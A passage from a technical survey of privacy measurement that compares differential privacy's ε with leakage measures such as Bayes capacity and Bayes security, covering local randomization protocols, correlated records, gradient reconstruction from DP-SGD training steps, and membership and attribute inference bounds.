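| Symmetric unary encoding | 50 bits, each flipped with the same probability | 4.5 | 9% |
| Optimized local hashing | A random hash function and one of 21 scrambled buckets | 9.65 | 19% |
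| Optimized unary encoding | 50 bits, with the true one kept half the time | 9.66 | 19% |
| Subset selection | A set of 2 values that may include the true one | 11.4 | 23% |
| Generalized randomized response | One value, true 29% of the time | 14.5 | 29% |

A privacy notice would give the same ε for the first and last protocols, but a guesser succeeds nearly eight times as often against the last. Generalized randomized response reaches the 2011 limit of Alvim and colleagues, so no protocol with ε = 3 can help a guesser more. The thresholding protocol's figure is partly due to its being labeled ε = 3. Its cutoff destroys some information, and at these settings the largest ratio in its table corresponds to an ε of about 2.3.

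Some of these differences hold against every observer. Thresholding refines symmetric unary encoding at any cutoff between 0.5 and 1, so it never leaks more than that encoding does. It refines optimized unary encoding only if the cutoff is high enough for the ε in use. A cutoff of 0.95 is high enough at ε = 3 but not at ε = 5. Compared bit by bit, neither the symmetric nor the optimized encoding refines the other. With 50 values, the optimized version has the higher Bayes capacity up to an ε of about 7 and the lower capacity beyond that. Because it keeps the true bit only half the time, its capacity levels off near 25 however large ε becomes. Judging by ε alone, one would expect no protection at such large values.

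A protocol that leaks less to every observer also gives less information to the collector, who is estimating how many users hold each value, so the estimates are less accurate. Binary local hashing is the safest protocol in the table because it maps 50 values to two buckets, which loses most of the information.

The exact table also exposed an error in a 2022 analysis by Gursoy and colleagues, which gave a formula for how often an attacker correctly guesses a value protected by local hashing. For two values, two buckets and ε = 3, the formula gives 95 percent. But a random hash function puts both values in the same bucket half the time, and the output then reveals nothing about which value it was. The attacker is right 95 percent of the time in one half of cases and 50 percent in the other, or 73 percent overall. The error came from dividing by the average number of values in a bucket instead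 of averaging one divided by that number. For optimized hashing with 50 values the gap is small, with the formula giving 21 percent and the correct figure being 19.

### What each kind of measure asks of its reader

ε is useful because it requires no assumptions about the observer. A company does not know what its customers' insurers, employers or former spouses already know, but an ε guarantee covers them all. The guarantee still holds after further processing of the output, and the ε values of successive releases add up to a bound on the total. Bayes capacity does not depend on the observer's prior knowledge either, but multiplying the capacities of several outputs gives a loose bound on their combined leakage when they concern the same fact, as the two scores in the previous section did.

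The complaint against ε is that nobody can tell from the number how much danger a person is in. Part of the answer is that ε becomes a risk once someone supplies a prior. Seeing the output multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε, so from a 10 percent prior the probability can rise to:

- 23 percent with ε = 1
- 69 percent with ε = 3
- 99.7 percent with ε = 8

Differential privacy bounds what the worst output can reveal, however rarely that output occurs. Leakage measures take its frequency into account, and their results can be easy to understand, as in "one guess succeeds 29 percent of the time instead of 2 percent." But such a result holds only for the stated prior and goal, and because it is an average, it can hide an output that exposes a few people completely.

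Much of this disagreement is avoidable when the question is whether one record was in the data. The trade-off function does not depend on a prior, and anyone can use it to calculate the leakage for any prior and attacker's goal they choose. A developer who publishes this function therefore gives readers both ε and the risk. For secrets with many possible values, no single curve provides this information, and the comparison of local protocols suggests that ε alone is then a poor guide to choosing a system.

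### Records that depend on one another

Differential privacy also differs from leakage measures in how it treats related records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) starts with independent records, for which the two approaches are equivalent. In that case, a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when no output can multiply any observer's expected gain about any single record by more than e^ε, whatever each record's distribution.

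Knowing something about that distribution can lower the factor. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering, 2026) studies counts released with Laplace noise, the standard random error for an ε guarantee, and assumes that every type of record has probability at least a. For a yes/no property, the limit on the factor is then 1/(a + (1 − a) · e^−ε). With ε = 3 and a minimum of 10 percent, the limit is 6.9 instead of 20. With the same minimum, a publisher willing to accept a factor of 2.72, the usual limit for ε = 1, could use about a sixth less noise. These results hold only if the publisher is right about the minimum and the records are independent.

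The match fails when the records are not independent. In an example by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, which Saeidian and colleagues repeat, Bob's medical record contains a sensitive value j, and the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with noise added at ε = 0.1, a strict setting that gives a typical error of about 10. An observer who knows how the count relates to Bob's value can divide it by 10,000 and round to recover j. The chance that the noise changes the rounded result is around e^−500.

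Saeidian and colleagues prove that such leaks can come arbitrarily close to publishing the record itself. In an example of their construction, a database holds 101 yes/no records, and the first has a 10 percent chance of being "no." Half the time the other 100 all copy the first, and otherwise they form a random pattern. The publisher adds noise to the share of "yes" answers and releases it with ε = 0.1. If the records were independent, no output could raise the probability that the first record is "no" above about 11 percent. With these correlated records, the published share is zero or less in about 3 percent of runs, and that output raises the probability to 94 percent. Saeidian and colleagues concede that correlations this strong may look pathological, but the result still holds when the chance of copying shrinks as the database grows, as long as it does not shrink too fast.

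The founders of differential privacy promised that taking part would reveal almost nothing more about a person than staying out. That promise holds here, because Bob's record changes the count by at most one, so the observer would have learned his value even if he had refused to join. Defenders of differential privacy are right that no useful statistic could prevent all such inferences. The objection that this leakage breaks the promise has more force when the related records come from the same person, or from a family that would have stayed out together. A publisher can then treat the whole group as one record. If all 101 records belong to one group, an ε of 0.1 per record becomes 10.1 for the group, and restoring 0.1 takes 101 times as much noise.

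A similar problem arises when one person scrambles related answers separately, such as an income bracket and a postcode. *Dependency Triad* (2026) splits the total leak about an attribute into a direct part, from its own scrambled value, and an indirect part, from the correlated attributes. Ordinary correlation measures are a bad guide to the indirect part. In an example from *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025), the correlation coefficient is 0.357, which is conventionally considered weak. But two of the first attribute's four values each always occur with their own value of the second. The scrambled second attribute therefore helps an observer tell those two values apart as much as the scrambled first attribute does, so it leaks the full ε. If the person reports both attributes with ε = 0.5, that pair of values is protected only at ε = 1.

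## A training step as a channel: recovering a batch from noisy gradients

In federated learning, the operator of the central server may try to recover the photographs or patient files behind the update that a phone or hospital sends, which would reveal more than whether someone's record was used. DP-SGD is the usual defense. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) models one step of DP-SGD as a channel and uses the channel's Bayes capacity to measure how much the step can reveal.

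### One step, line by line

At the start of a step, the device and the server both have the current weights. Then:

1. The device draws a batch of L records at random from its data. This batch is the secret.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each record.
3. It clips each gradient. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length R, the device shrinks it to length R without changing its direction.
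4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
6. It divides the result by L and sends it to the server. This noisy average is the observation.
7. The server multiplies the average by a step size, subtracts it from the weights and sends out the new weights.

Suppose the model has a single weight, R is 1, and the batch holds two records with gradients 3 and −0.5. Clipping turns the 3 into 1, so the sum is 0.5. If the noise is 0.4, the device sends (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. The operator knows the weights, the loss function, L, R and σ, but not the records or the noise.

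In the first layer of a simple network, each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products. For one image, the gradient for that neuron's weights is therefore the image multiplied by a single number. With a batch of one and no noise, the operator can read the image off the update, apart from its overall brightness. With a batch of 128, each neuron's gradient is a different mixture of 128 images, and the operator has to separate them.

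### Two channels in a row

Once the device has drawn the batch, steps 2 to 4 form a deterministic channel C from batches to sums. Step 5 is a noise channel D from sums to noisy sums. Dividing by L doesn't affect the leakage, since the operator knows L. The whole step is the cascade C · D.

Biswas and colleagues prove that the capacity of this cascade equals the capacity of D alone. The row of C · D for a given batch is the row of D for that batch's sum. Batches with the same sum therefore have identical rows, and repeating a row does not change the largest entry in any column. For example, suppose four batches are equally likely, two share one sum and the other two share another, and D has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) from the membership example. The capacity is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, and the chance of naming the right batch rises by that factor, from 25 to 37.5 percent.

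An analyst can therefore measure the risk without examining the network or the data. The result requires every possible input to D to be the sum for some batch. Otherwise, D has rows that the cascade lacks, and D's capacity is only an upper bound on the cascade's. Biswas and colleagues assumed in their 2024 paper that every batch has a different sum, but the 2025 theorem does not need that assumption.

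### Gaussian noise on one number

With continuous outputs, one finds the capacity by taking the highest probability density that any input gives each output and integrating over all outputs.

Let the input be one number between −R and R. An output y inside this range is likeliest when the input is y itself, and the density there is the peak of the normal curve, 1/(σ√(2π)). The range has length 2R, so it contributes 2R/(σ√(2π)). An output above R is likeliest when the input is R, and one below −R when the input is −R. These two tails are each half of a normal curve, so together they contribute 1. The result is:

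capacity = 1 + 2R / (σ√(2π))

With R = 1, it comes to:

- 1.20 for σ = 4
- 1.40 for σ = 2
- 1.80 for σ = 1
- 2.60 for σ = 0.5
- 8.98 for σ = 0.1

The condition on the inputs matters. If the only possible inputs are −1 and 1, the true capacity at σ = 1 is 1.68, slightly below the formula's 1.80. At σ = 0.1 the true capacity is 2.00, because the operator can almost always tell which of the two values the input was, but the formula gives 8.98.

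The formula depends on the noise only through the peak height of its density. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, use this to show that uniform noise is best for a given variance, among symmetric distributions whose density never increases away from the center, because it has the lowest peak. With R = σ = 1, it lowers the capacity from 1.80 to 1.58. But choosing noise only to minimize capacity leaves no ε guarantee, because uniform noise is bounded, so an extreme output rules out some inputs completely and makes ε infinite.

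### Gaussian noise on many weights

With p weights, the clipped vector lies in a p-dimensional ball of radius R. The derivation is the same. An output inside the ball is likeliest when the input equals it, and an output outside the ball is likeliest when the input is the nearest point on the surface. This gives:

capacity = R^p / (Γ(p/2 + 1) · 2^(p/2) · σ^p) + (1/Γ(p/2)) · S

where S is the sum, over i from 0 to p − 1, of binom(p − 1, i) · Γ((p − i)/2) · (R/(σ√2))^i

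Here binom(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers n.

If R is 0, every gradient is zero, the output is pure noise, and the capacity must be 1. The formula gives 1, because the ball's term vanishes and only the i = 0 term of S remains, which is Γ(p/2). The version that Biswas and colleagues print in both papers gives 2, because it has an extra factor of 2 in front of the sum. Their proof contains a factor of ½ that is missing from the theorem. Restoring it gives the formula above, which agrees with the one Issa and colleagues published in 2023. The error can at most double the capacity, which matters for a model with two weights but not for one with thousands.

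Mourtada (2023), in *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity*, studies the same integral for data compression and expresses it geometrically. For a disc with perimeter P and area A, the capacity is 1 + P/(2σ√(2π)) + A/(2πσ²). In higher dimensions the sum still starts with 1 but has more terms, which involve further measures of size. The second term is the set's "Gaussian width" divided by σ. For a ball, this term is just under R√p/σ. An inequality in the same paper implies that the capacity is at most e raised to the second term.

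For a ball with R = σ, the formula gives:

| Number of weights | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | about 17,000 |
| 1,000 | about 4 × 10¹³ |
| 13,700 | about 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The logarithm of the capacity grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Issa and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that their bound goes to zero as the number of weights grows, but their formula gives the values in the table.

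### When the bound is empty

A capacity of 5 × 10⁵⁰ still limits someone who tries to guess every pixel exactly with no idea what the picture looks like. A 16-by-16 image with 256 shades of gray has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible versions, so even a chance 5 × 10⁵⁰ times better than 1 in 10⁶¹⁶ is negligible. Real observers know more than that beforehand. If the operator has a shortlist of 1,000 equally likely photographs, a capacity above 1,000 gives no protection, and with R = σ the formula exceeds 1,000 at 52 weights. If the operator only wants to know which of ten digits an image shows, a capacity of 10 is already too high.

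So far R has been the length of one clipped gradient, which is right for an operator who knows the other records in the batch and can subtract their gradients. If the whole batch is secret, the sum of its L gradients can be L times as long, while the noise stays the same. With 128 records and σ = 1.23, the ratio of radius to noise is then 104 instead of 0.81. The published formula omits L, so it understates the bound for a whole batch.

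There is also an error in the other direction, because real gradients fill very little of the ball. For fixed weights, the gradient of a 16-by-16 image depends only on its 256 pixel values and its label, so the possible gradients for a given label lie on a surface with at most 256 dimensions inside a space of 13,700. Mourtada's geometric form depends only on the set of possible gradients, not on the space around it. If the surface were a flat 256-dimensional ball with R = σ, the capacity would be about 7 million instead of 5 × 10⁵⁰. A strongly curved surface could have a higher capacity, and its shape is hard to measure for a real network. The limit on dimension also does not help much with a full batch, since 128 such images have 32,768 pixels, more than the network has weights.

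Issa and colleagues show that if the trainer instead clips each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and adds Laplace noise rather than Gaussian, the capacity of a step stays finite however many weights there are. With the clipping limit equal to the noise's standard deviation, the capacity approaches e^√2, or about 4.1. But this kind of clipping shrinks most gradients drastically. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 13,700 coordinates has absolute values that add up to 117, so the trainer would have to shrink it 117-fold to meet a limit of 1.

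### The experiment

Biswas and colleagues tested capacity against a real attack. They trained a small three-layer network with 13,700 weights on MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 images of clothes). They reduced the images to 16 by 16 pixels and trained for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128.

They compared Gaussian noise with von Mises-Fisher (VMF) noise, which changes only a vector's direction. The trainer rescales the averaged gradient to length 1 and then replaces it with a random vector of the same length that tends to point the same way. A parameter κ sets how strong that tendency is, and κ = 0 gives a completely random direction. Every possible output is also a possible input, so the capacity is the surface area of the sphere multiplied by the density's peak:

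capacity = 2 · κ^(p/2 − 1) · e^κ / (Γ(p/2) · 2^(p/2) · I(κ))

where I is the modified Bessel function of order p/2 − 1. For 13,700 weights and the values of κ in the experiment, this is close to e^(κ − κ²/2p). At κ = 75 it is about 3 × 10³².

The attack was Inverting Gradients, published in 2020. It starts from made-up images, calculates their gradient, and adjusts the images until their gradient points in the same direction as the one observed. The measure of success is the mean squared error between the real and the recovered images, so a higher error means better protection. These are the MNIST results, with the two kinds of noise matched by ε:

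| ε | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, VMF | Attack's error, Gaussian | Attack's error, VMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 86.56% | 32.97% | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| 2.48 | 88.80% | 41.82% | 3.57 | 4.39 |
| 41.02 | 90.91% | 69.40% | 3.04 | 4.35 |
| 112.28 | 91.59% | 75.35% | 2.89 | 4.34 |

Without privacy protection, the network reached 93.99 percent accuracy. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern, with accuracies at ε = 0.49 of 74.89 percent under Gaussian noise and 44.95 percent under VMF noise. At every ε in the table, Gaussian noise gave the better model, but VMF noise protected the data better. As ε grew, the attack improved steadily against Gaussian noise but hardly at all against VMF noise. Biswas and colleagues conclude that ε is a poor guide to reconstruction risk when comparing different kinds of noise, and that Bayes capacity is a better one.

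The gap arises mainly because the two methods added very different amounts of noise at the same ε. In a Gaussian step, one record can change the gradient sum by at most its clipped length, whatever the batch size. For VMF noise, the privacy calculation assumes that changing one record could reverse the whole batch's gradient, so it requires enough noise to hide that reversal. At κ = 75 and 13,700 weights, the noisy vector is on average 89.7 degrees away from the true gradient, which is almost a random direction. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1.23, the average gradient would be about 48 degrees off if it had length 1. Both the network and an attacker can therefore learn much more from the Gaussian gradient.

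The match in ε is also doubtful. Biswas and colleagues calculate ε for VMF noise with N = 3, the number of epochs, but three epochs in batches of 128 from 60,000 images take about 1,400 noisy steps. If the calculation covers only three steps, the stated values are too low. Their formula for a single step supports this suspicion. It implies that, in the worst case, VMF noise at κ = 75 hides a record about as well as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.78, yet the table pairs it with σ = 1.23. A corrected match would give VMF noise a smaller κ, which would lower its accuracy further and probably make reconstruction even harder.

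### Does capacity predict the attack?

Biswas and colleagues report that settings with similar capacities gave similar errors, whichever kind of noise they used, but their numbers support a weaker claim. In their formula for Gaussian noise, R is the number of layers, because the software clips each layer's gradient to length 1 separately. With R = 3, Gaussian noise at σ = 1.23 has a capacity of about 10¹²³, while VMF noise at κ = 400 has about 10¹⁷¹. The Gaussian setting should therefore be safer, but the attack did better against it, with an error of 3.92 compared with 4.34.

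The conflict disappears if R is the radius for the whole batch, which the attack was trying to recover. The Gaussian capacity at σ = 1.23 is then above 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, higher than at any VMF setting. With this radius, capacity ranks the two kinds of noise correctly, and within each kind higher capacity goes with lower error. But the capacity ranges for the two kinds of noise no longer overlap, so the experiment cannot show that equal capacity means equal error.

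A comparison at equal accuracy would be more useful to a developer than one at equal ε. Biswas and colleagues write that VMF noise still protects better when the accuracies match. With batches of 128 the accuracies never match, since the worst Gaussian model beats the best VMF model in their tables. They come closest with batches of 16:

| Data, batches of 16 | Noise | Accuracy | Attack's error |
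|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 68.5% | 3.85 |
| MNIST | VMF, κ = 400 | 66.9% | 4.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 57.2% | 2.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VMF, κ = 400 | 56.1% | 2.76 |

VMF noise has a small advantage on MNIST and none on Fashion-MNIST, so most of its protection in the main experiment came from the amount of noise rather than its shape.

The error is a rough measure of what an attacker learns. On MNIST, clipping without noise raised it from 1.37 to 2.64, which is half of the total increase at σ = 1.23. Yet a channel without noise has the highest possible capacity, and the digits in the recovered images were still easy to recognize. The 2024 paper also cautions that a lower capacity need not mean a higher squared error, although the two went together in its tests. Capacity limits every attack with non-negative gains, but a limit of 10³² is too loose to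 rank actual attacks.

The experiment also used only one successful attack. Biswas and colleagues tried an older one, Deep Leakage from Gradients, but it failed under even the lightest noise. Newer attacks are stronger. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator trained to remove noise, and reports better reconstructions than earlier attacks from gradients with Gaussian noise. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports 75 percent accuracy in recovering batches of 20 images from clipped and noisy gradients, and 88 percent for batches of 150 under weaker noise. But even the stronger noise, used for the batches of 20, was only about 0.001 times the clipping length if the device adds it after averaging, whereas the weakest noise in the VMF comparison was 0.174 times. *SOMP* (2026), an attack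 on the gradients of language models, recovers less text as the noise grows, and eventually nothing meaningful. That test added noise without clipping each record, so it did not test DP-SGD.

The theory assumes that the attacker considers all feasible images equally likely. Capacity covers other priors too, so the bound still holds if this assumption is wrong, but the actual risk may be very different. For example, a hospital's scans all look similar, and an attacker who knows what they look like needs much less information from the update to reconstruct them.

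### Many steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and the server observes all of them. By the product rule for successive observations, the capacity of a whole run is at most the product of the capacities of its steps, even though each step's starting weights depend on the earlier steps.

As with the two scores from separately trained models, the product of the per-step capacities can be far too high. Suppose a record's gradient is the same number at every step, between −1 and 1, and the device adds fresh noise with σ = 1 each time. After 100 steps the operator can average the outputs, which is equivalent to seeing the number once with σ = 0.1. The true capacity is 8.98, but the product is 1.80¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁵. In real training the weights change, so later gradients can reveal something new, and the bound has to allow for every step doing so.

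Choosing batches at random offers little protection when a record's capacity is very large. If a record enters a step with probability q, a capacity of K for that record falls to 1 + q(K − 1), as when 1.5 became 1.05 in the earlier sampling example. For a single number with K = 1.80 and q = 128/60,000, the result is 1.0017. But for one record in the 13,700-weight network at σ = 1.23, K is 10⁴¹, and dividing it by 469 makes no practical difference.

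Over a long run, average information can stay much smaller than capacity. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) bounds the mutual information between one record and the full sequence of weights, for an observer who knows all the other records. The bound adds up over the steps and depends only on the sampling rates and the noise, not on the number of weights. For the Gaussian run at ε = 0.49, it comes to about 0.004 bits in total if each record's whole gradient has length at most 1. One step of the same run has a capacity of about 10³⁸ for that record. Both figures can be right, because a chance of 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ can grow by a factor of 10³⁸ without the operator learning anything useful.

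Bourne and Allison use rate-distortion theory to turn bits into image quality. The theory gives the smallest error achievable with a limited amount of information. One bit about a single normally distributed number can at best halve the typical error, while one bit spread over ten such independent numbers leaves at least 93 percent of the error. Bourne and Allison divide the error by that of someone who guesses the average image without seeing the training run, so a ratio of 1 means the run did not help. With ε = 8, the guaranteed ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image collections. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it was 0.51 at ε = 16, with accuracy one point below that of ordinary training.

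Bourne and Allison also ran a reconstruction attack against a single step on the full dataset and against 100 steps that each used a random 2 percent of it, with the same bound on information in both cases. The 100 steps were harder to exploit because the attacker did not know which of them included the target. The average error stayed above the guaranteed minimum both times, but the error for some individual images fell below it. The guarantee applies to the average over the population, so it does not protect every person equally.

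## Guessing facts about a single training record

The capacity of a training step is very large partly because it covers an observer who tries to recover everything. Most privacy complaints concern something narrower, such as whether one person's record was used or what one field of it contained. To study these questions, researchers usually assume an observer who knows the training procedure, every intermediate model and every training record except one. If the records are independent, a limit on what this observer can learn also applies to observers who know less.

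### Advantage and Bayes security

The advantage measures how much the model improves the observer's guess, compared with how much room for improvement there was:

advantage = (success with the model − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The advantage is also the share of the observer's mistakes that the model removes. In the membership example with a 50/50 prior, the observer is wrong 50 percent of the time without the score and 25 percent with it, so the advantage is 0.5. With the 10 percent prior, the observer is wrong 10 percent of the time either way, so the advantage is 0.

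Bayes security is one minus the largest advantage over all priors, so 1 means no leak and 0 means that some observer is always right. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved that the largest advantage occurs when the observer hesitates between just two secrets and considers them equally likely. One can show this in two steps:

1. Rank the secrets from most to least likely. Any prior is a mixture of uniform priors on the top secret, the top two, the top three and so on. The top secret is a best guess under each of these, so the baseline error of the mixture is the average of their baseline errors. After the observation, the error of the mixture is at least the average of their errors, because an observer who knew which uniform prior applied could only do better. Some uniform prior therefore gives at least as large an advantage as the original prior.
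2. Under a uniform prior on k secrets, the advantage is the sum of the column maxima of their rows, minus 1, divided by k − 1. Pick one row as a reference. In each column, the maximum exceeds the reference entry by at most the total amount by which the other rows exceed it. Adding up the columns shows that the advantage is at most the average distance between the reference row and the k − 1 others. It therefore cannot exceed the largest distance between any two rows, and a 50/50 prior on those two secrets reaches that value.

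The distance here is the total variation distance, which is the sum of the differences in probability over the outputs that are likelier under the first row. In the membership example, only the high score is likelier for a member, so the distance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Bayes security is one minus the largest such distance, so it is also 0.5 in this example. The distance equals the δ of differential privacy when ε is 0.

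### How it differs from Bayes capacity

With two secrets, the column maxima add up to 1 plus the total variation distance, so capacity and Bayes security determine each other, and a capacity of 1.5 corresponds to a Bayes security of 0.5. With three or more secrets, channels with the same capacity can have different Bayes securities. The two three-secret channels used earlier to show the limits of capacity both have capacity 2. In the first, secrets a and c never produce the same output, so an observer deciding between them can always tell which is correct from the output, and the Bayes security is 0. The second outputs the true value with probability 2/3, so the total variation distance between any two rows is 0.5 and the Bayes security is 0.5.

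Capacity reaches its maximum when all secrets are equally likely, and each measure gives its tightest limits for priors close to its own worst case. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recommend capacity for deterministic programs with many roughly equally likely secrets. Bayes security is useless there because it is 0 for any deterministic program that leaks at all. For example, a login page scores 0 because someone who knows that the PIN is either 1234 or 5678 can find out which by trying one. They recommend Bayes security when only a few secrets are plausible, such as when someone watches encrypted traffic to work out which of a few websites a person is visiting.

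Bayes security can also be too reassuring. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider randomized response with a million possible values and ε = 10. The Bayes security is 0.978, so an observer choosing between two equally likely values is right only 51.1 percent of the time, and they take this as a sign that the mechanism is safe against such a guess. But the mechanism reports the true value in 2.2 percent of runs. An observer who initially considers all the values equally likely can therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to 2.2 percent, a factor of about 21,500. And if the observer with two candidates sees the mechanism report one of them, that candidate is the true value with 99.995 percent probability.

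The two measures behave alike when an observer combines channels. The Bayes security of two independent observations of the same secret is at least the product of their separate values. For the scores from two separately trained models, this lower bound is 0.25, while the true value is 0.45. But Bayes security has no counterpart to the Miracle Theorem. It limits how well an observer can guess the exact secret, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note that this limit does not extend to every other goal.

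### A formula for DP-SGD

Cherubin and colleagues used Bayes security to derive a short formula for DP-SGD. Let T be the number of steps, p the chance that a given record is in the batch at each step, C the clipping length, and σC the standard deviation of the noise. The proof goes as follows:

1. **Two candidates are enough.** The secret might be which of thousands of records was in the training set. By the theorem above, one only has to consider the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart, each with probability one half.
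2. **Gradients leak at least as much as weights.** Suppose the observer sees the unknown record's own clipped gradient at every step, with noise added, or only noise when the record is not in the batch. The observer knows the other records, so they can add a random batch of those records' gradients and compute each new set of weights. The weights are therefore a processed version of the noisy gradients, and processing never lowers Bayes security.
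3. **One normal distribution replaces many.** The record may or may not be in the batch at each step, which gives 2^T possible patterns. The observer's view is a mixture of 2^T normal distributions, and nobody has a tight formula for the distance between two such mixtures. Cherubin and colleagues replace each mixture with a single normal distribution centered on the average, which is p times the gradient.
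4. **The distance now has a formula.** Two candidates' gradients can point in opposite directions, so they differ by at most 2C at each step and by 2C√T over the whole run. Multiplied by p, this is the distance between the two centers.

The result is:

Bayes security ≥ 1 − erf( p√T / (√2 · σ) ) − an error of order √(pT)/σ

Here erf is the error function, which gives the probability that a normal variable lies within a certain distance of its mean. With p = 0.001, T = 5,000 and σ = 1, the argument is 0.001 × 70.7 / 1.414 = 0.05, and erf(0.05) = 0.056. If we ignore the error term, the Bayes security is 0.944, so an observer who starts with two equally likely candidates guesses correctly 52.8 percent of the time.

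A trainer can also solve the formula for p. To limit an observer to 51 percent over 5,000 steps, p must be about 0.00035σ. With σ = 1 and batches of 128, this requires a training set of about 360,000 records.

### How far to trust it

In this example the error term is of order √5, or about 2.2. Bayes security lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem on its own guarantees nothing here. The error term is small only if pT, the number of epochs, is far below σ², which is rarely true in practice.

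Confidence in the formula therefore depends on a numerical check. Cherubin and colleagues compared it with an accountant, a program that computes the privacy of the full mixture almost exactly but much more slowly. With p = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two agreed to within about 0.01 for up to 50 epochs and differed by about 0.02 at 100 epochs. The error was large for σ below 1, and the researchers advise against using the formula in that range.

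The error also goes in the unsafe direction, understating the observer's advantage. A single normal distribution loses information about which steps included the record, and that information helps the observer. In the example, adding up the evidence from the true mixtures gives an advantage of about 0.061 instead of 0.056, or 53.1 percent accuracy instead of 52.8. The difference is tiny, but it means the formula without its error term is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit.

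### Observers who must avoid false accusations

Bayes security also limits how many members an attack can catch. If the prior probability of membership is at most one half, the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus one minus the Bayes security. Cherubin and colleagues compared this with the limit from the trade-off function for a run with p = 0.0001, σ = 2 and 50 epochs:

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate, from Bayes security | Highest true-positive rate, from the trade-off function |
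|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

They consider the gap relatively small and suggest using the quick formula first, then the trade-off function if a tighter limit is necessary. The gap is small in percentage points, but it matters to an accuser. Suppose 10 percent of the candidates are members and the attack wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. Under the first limit, up to 30 percent of the people it flags could be members. Under the second, at most 12 percent could be, hardly more than the 10 percent prior.

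Choosing the amount of noise by advantage alone has the same problem. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that this lets a trainer add less noise than the standard method for the same advantage, but that attacks with few false positives may then succeed more often. Setting a target for the false positive and false negative rates avoids this. As an extreme example, suppose a program prints one record chosen at random from 10,000. The advantage against any given person is only 0.0001, yet every run exposes someone's record. For mechanisms that can fail this badly, the paper recommends the standard (ε, δ) method with δ far below one divided by the number of records.

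### Guessing one attribute

The same proof covers an observer who knows all of a record except one field, such as a person's age. Only step 4 changes. It now uses the distance between the gradients that the record would have with different values in that field. If the field hardly affects the gradient, the observer learns little about the field.

No general formula can take advantage of this. Cherubin and colleagues give a contrived loss function for which changing the attribute reverses the gradient, so guessing the attribute is exactly as easy as guessing membership. They therefore measure the distance during training, using a modified DP-SGD. At each step, it calculates the clipped gradient of every record in the batch for each possible value of the attribute, and saves the largest difference between any one record's gradients. If that difference is C/2 at every step instead of the maximum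 of 2C, the run with p = 0.001, T = 5,000 and σ = 1 has a Bayes security of 0.986 for the attribute, compared with 0.944 for membership.

The tests used two datasets. Adult contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the secret was a person's age, which had 73 possible values. Purchase covers 197,324 customers, and the secret was whether a customer had bought a certain item.

| | Bayes security, attribute | Bayes security, membership | Accuracy between two equally likely values, attribute | Accuracy between two equally likely candidates, membership |
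|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (model 83% accurate) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 53% | 56% |
| Purchase (model 73% accurate) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 51% | 57% |

A trainer who cares only about protecting the attribute could therefore add less noise. The 53 percent for Adult applies to an observer who has already narrowed the age down to two values. If all 73 ages are equally likely, a blind guess succeeds 1.4 percent of the time, and a Bayes security of 0.93 means the observer can succeed at most 8.3 percent of the time.

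The method slows training considerably because it computes a gradient for each of 73 ages, although an approximation based on the average gradient cuts the extra time by about a factor of ten. The resulting number also depends on the data. If one unusual record produced the largest difference at some step, publishing the number may reveal that the record was in the training set. Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping the number private when membership is also sensitive. They argue that it reveals nothing about the attribute itself, because the calculation covers every possible value.

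### From a baseline to a success rate

Bayes security gives one number for the worst prior. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, start from the observer's actual baseline. If f is the trade-off function of the training procedure, then

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

When an observer knows all the other records, the same inequality applies to attribute inference, reconstruction to within a chosen distance of the real record, and singling out. Singling out means producing a description that fits the unknown record and none of the others, such as "a Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin." European data-protection law treats singling out as a sign that data are not anonymous.

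The proof compares the real model with a reference model trained without the unknown record:

1. The reference model carries no information about that record. An attack on it therefore succeeds no more often than the baseline.
2. For each possible value of the record, "the attack succeeds" is an event that depends on the trained model. By the definition of f, if the event has probability a under the reference model, it has probability at most 1 − f(a) under the real one.
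3. The observer's overall success is the average over the possible records. Because the curve 1 − f bends downwards, the average of its values is at most its value at the average. That average is at most the baseline, and the curve never falls as the baseline rises.

This argument holds for any definition of success, as long as the observer's reward lies between 0 and 1. In terms of gain functions, the result gives an upper bound on posterior vulnerability as a function of prior vulnerability.

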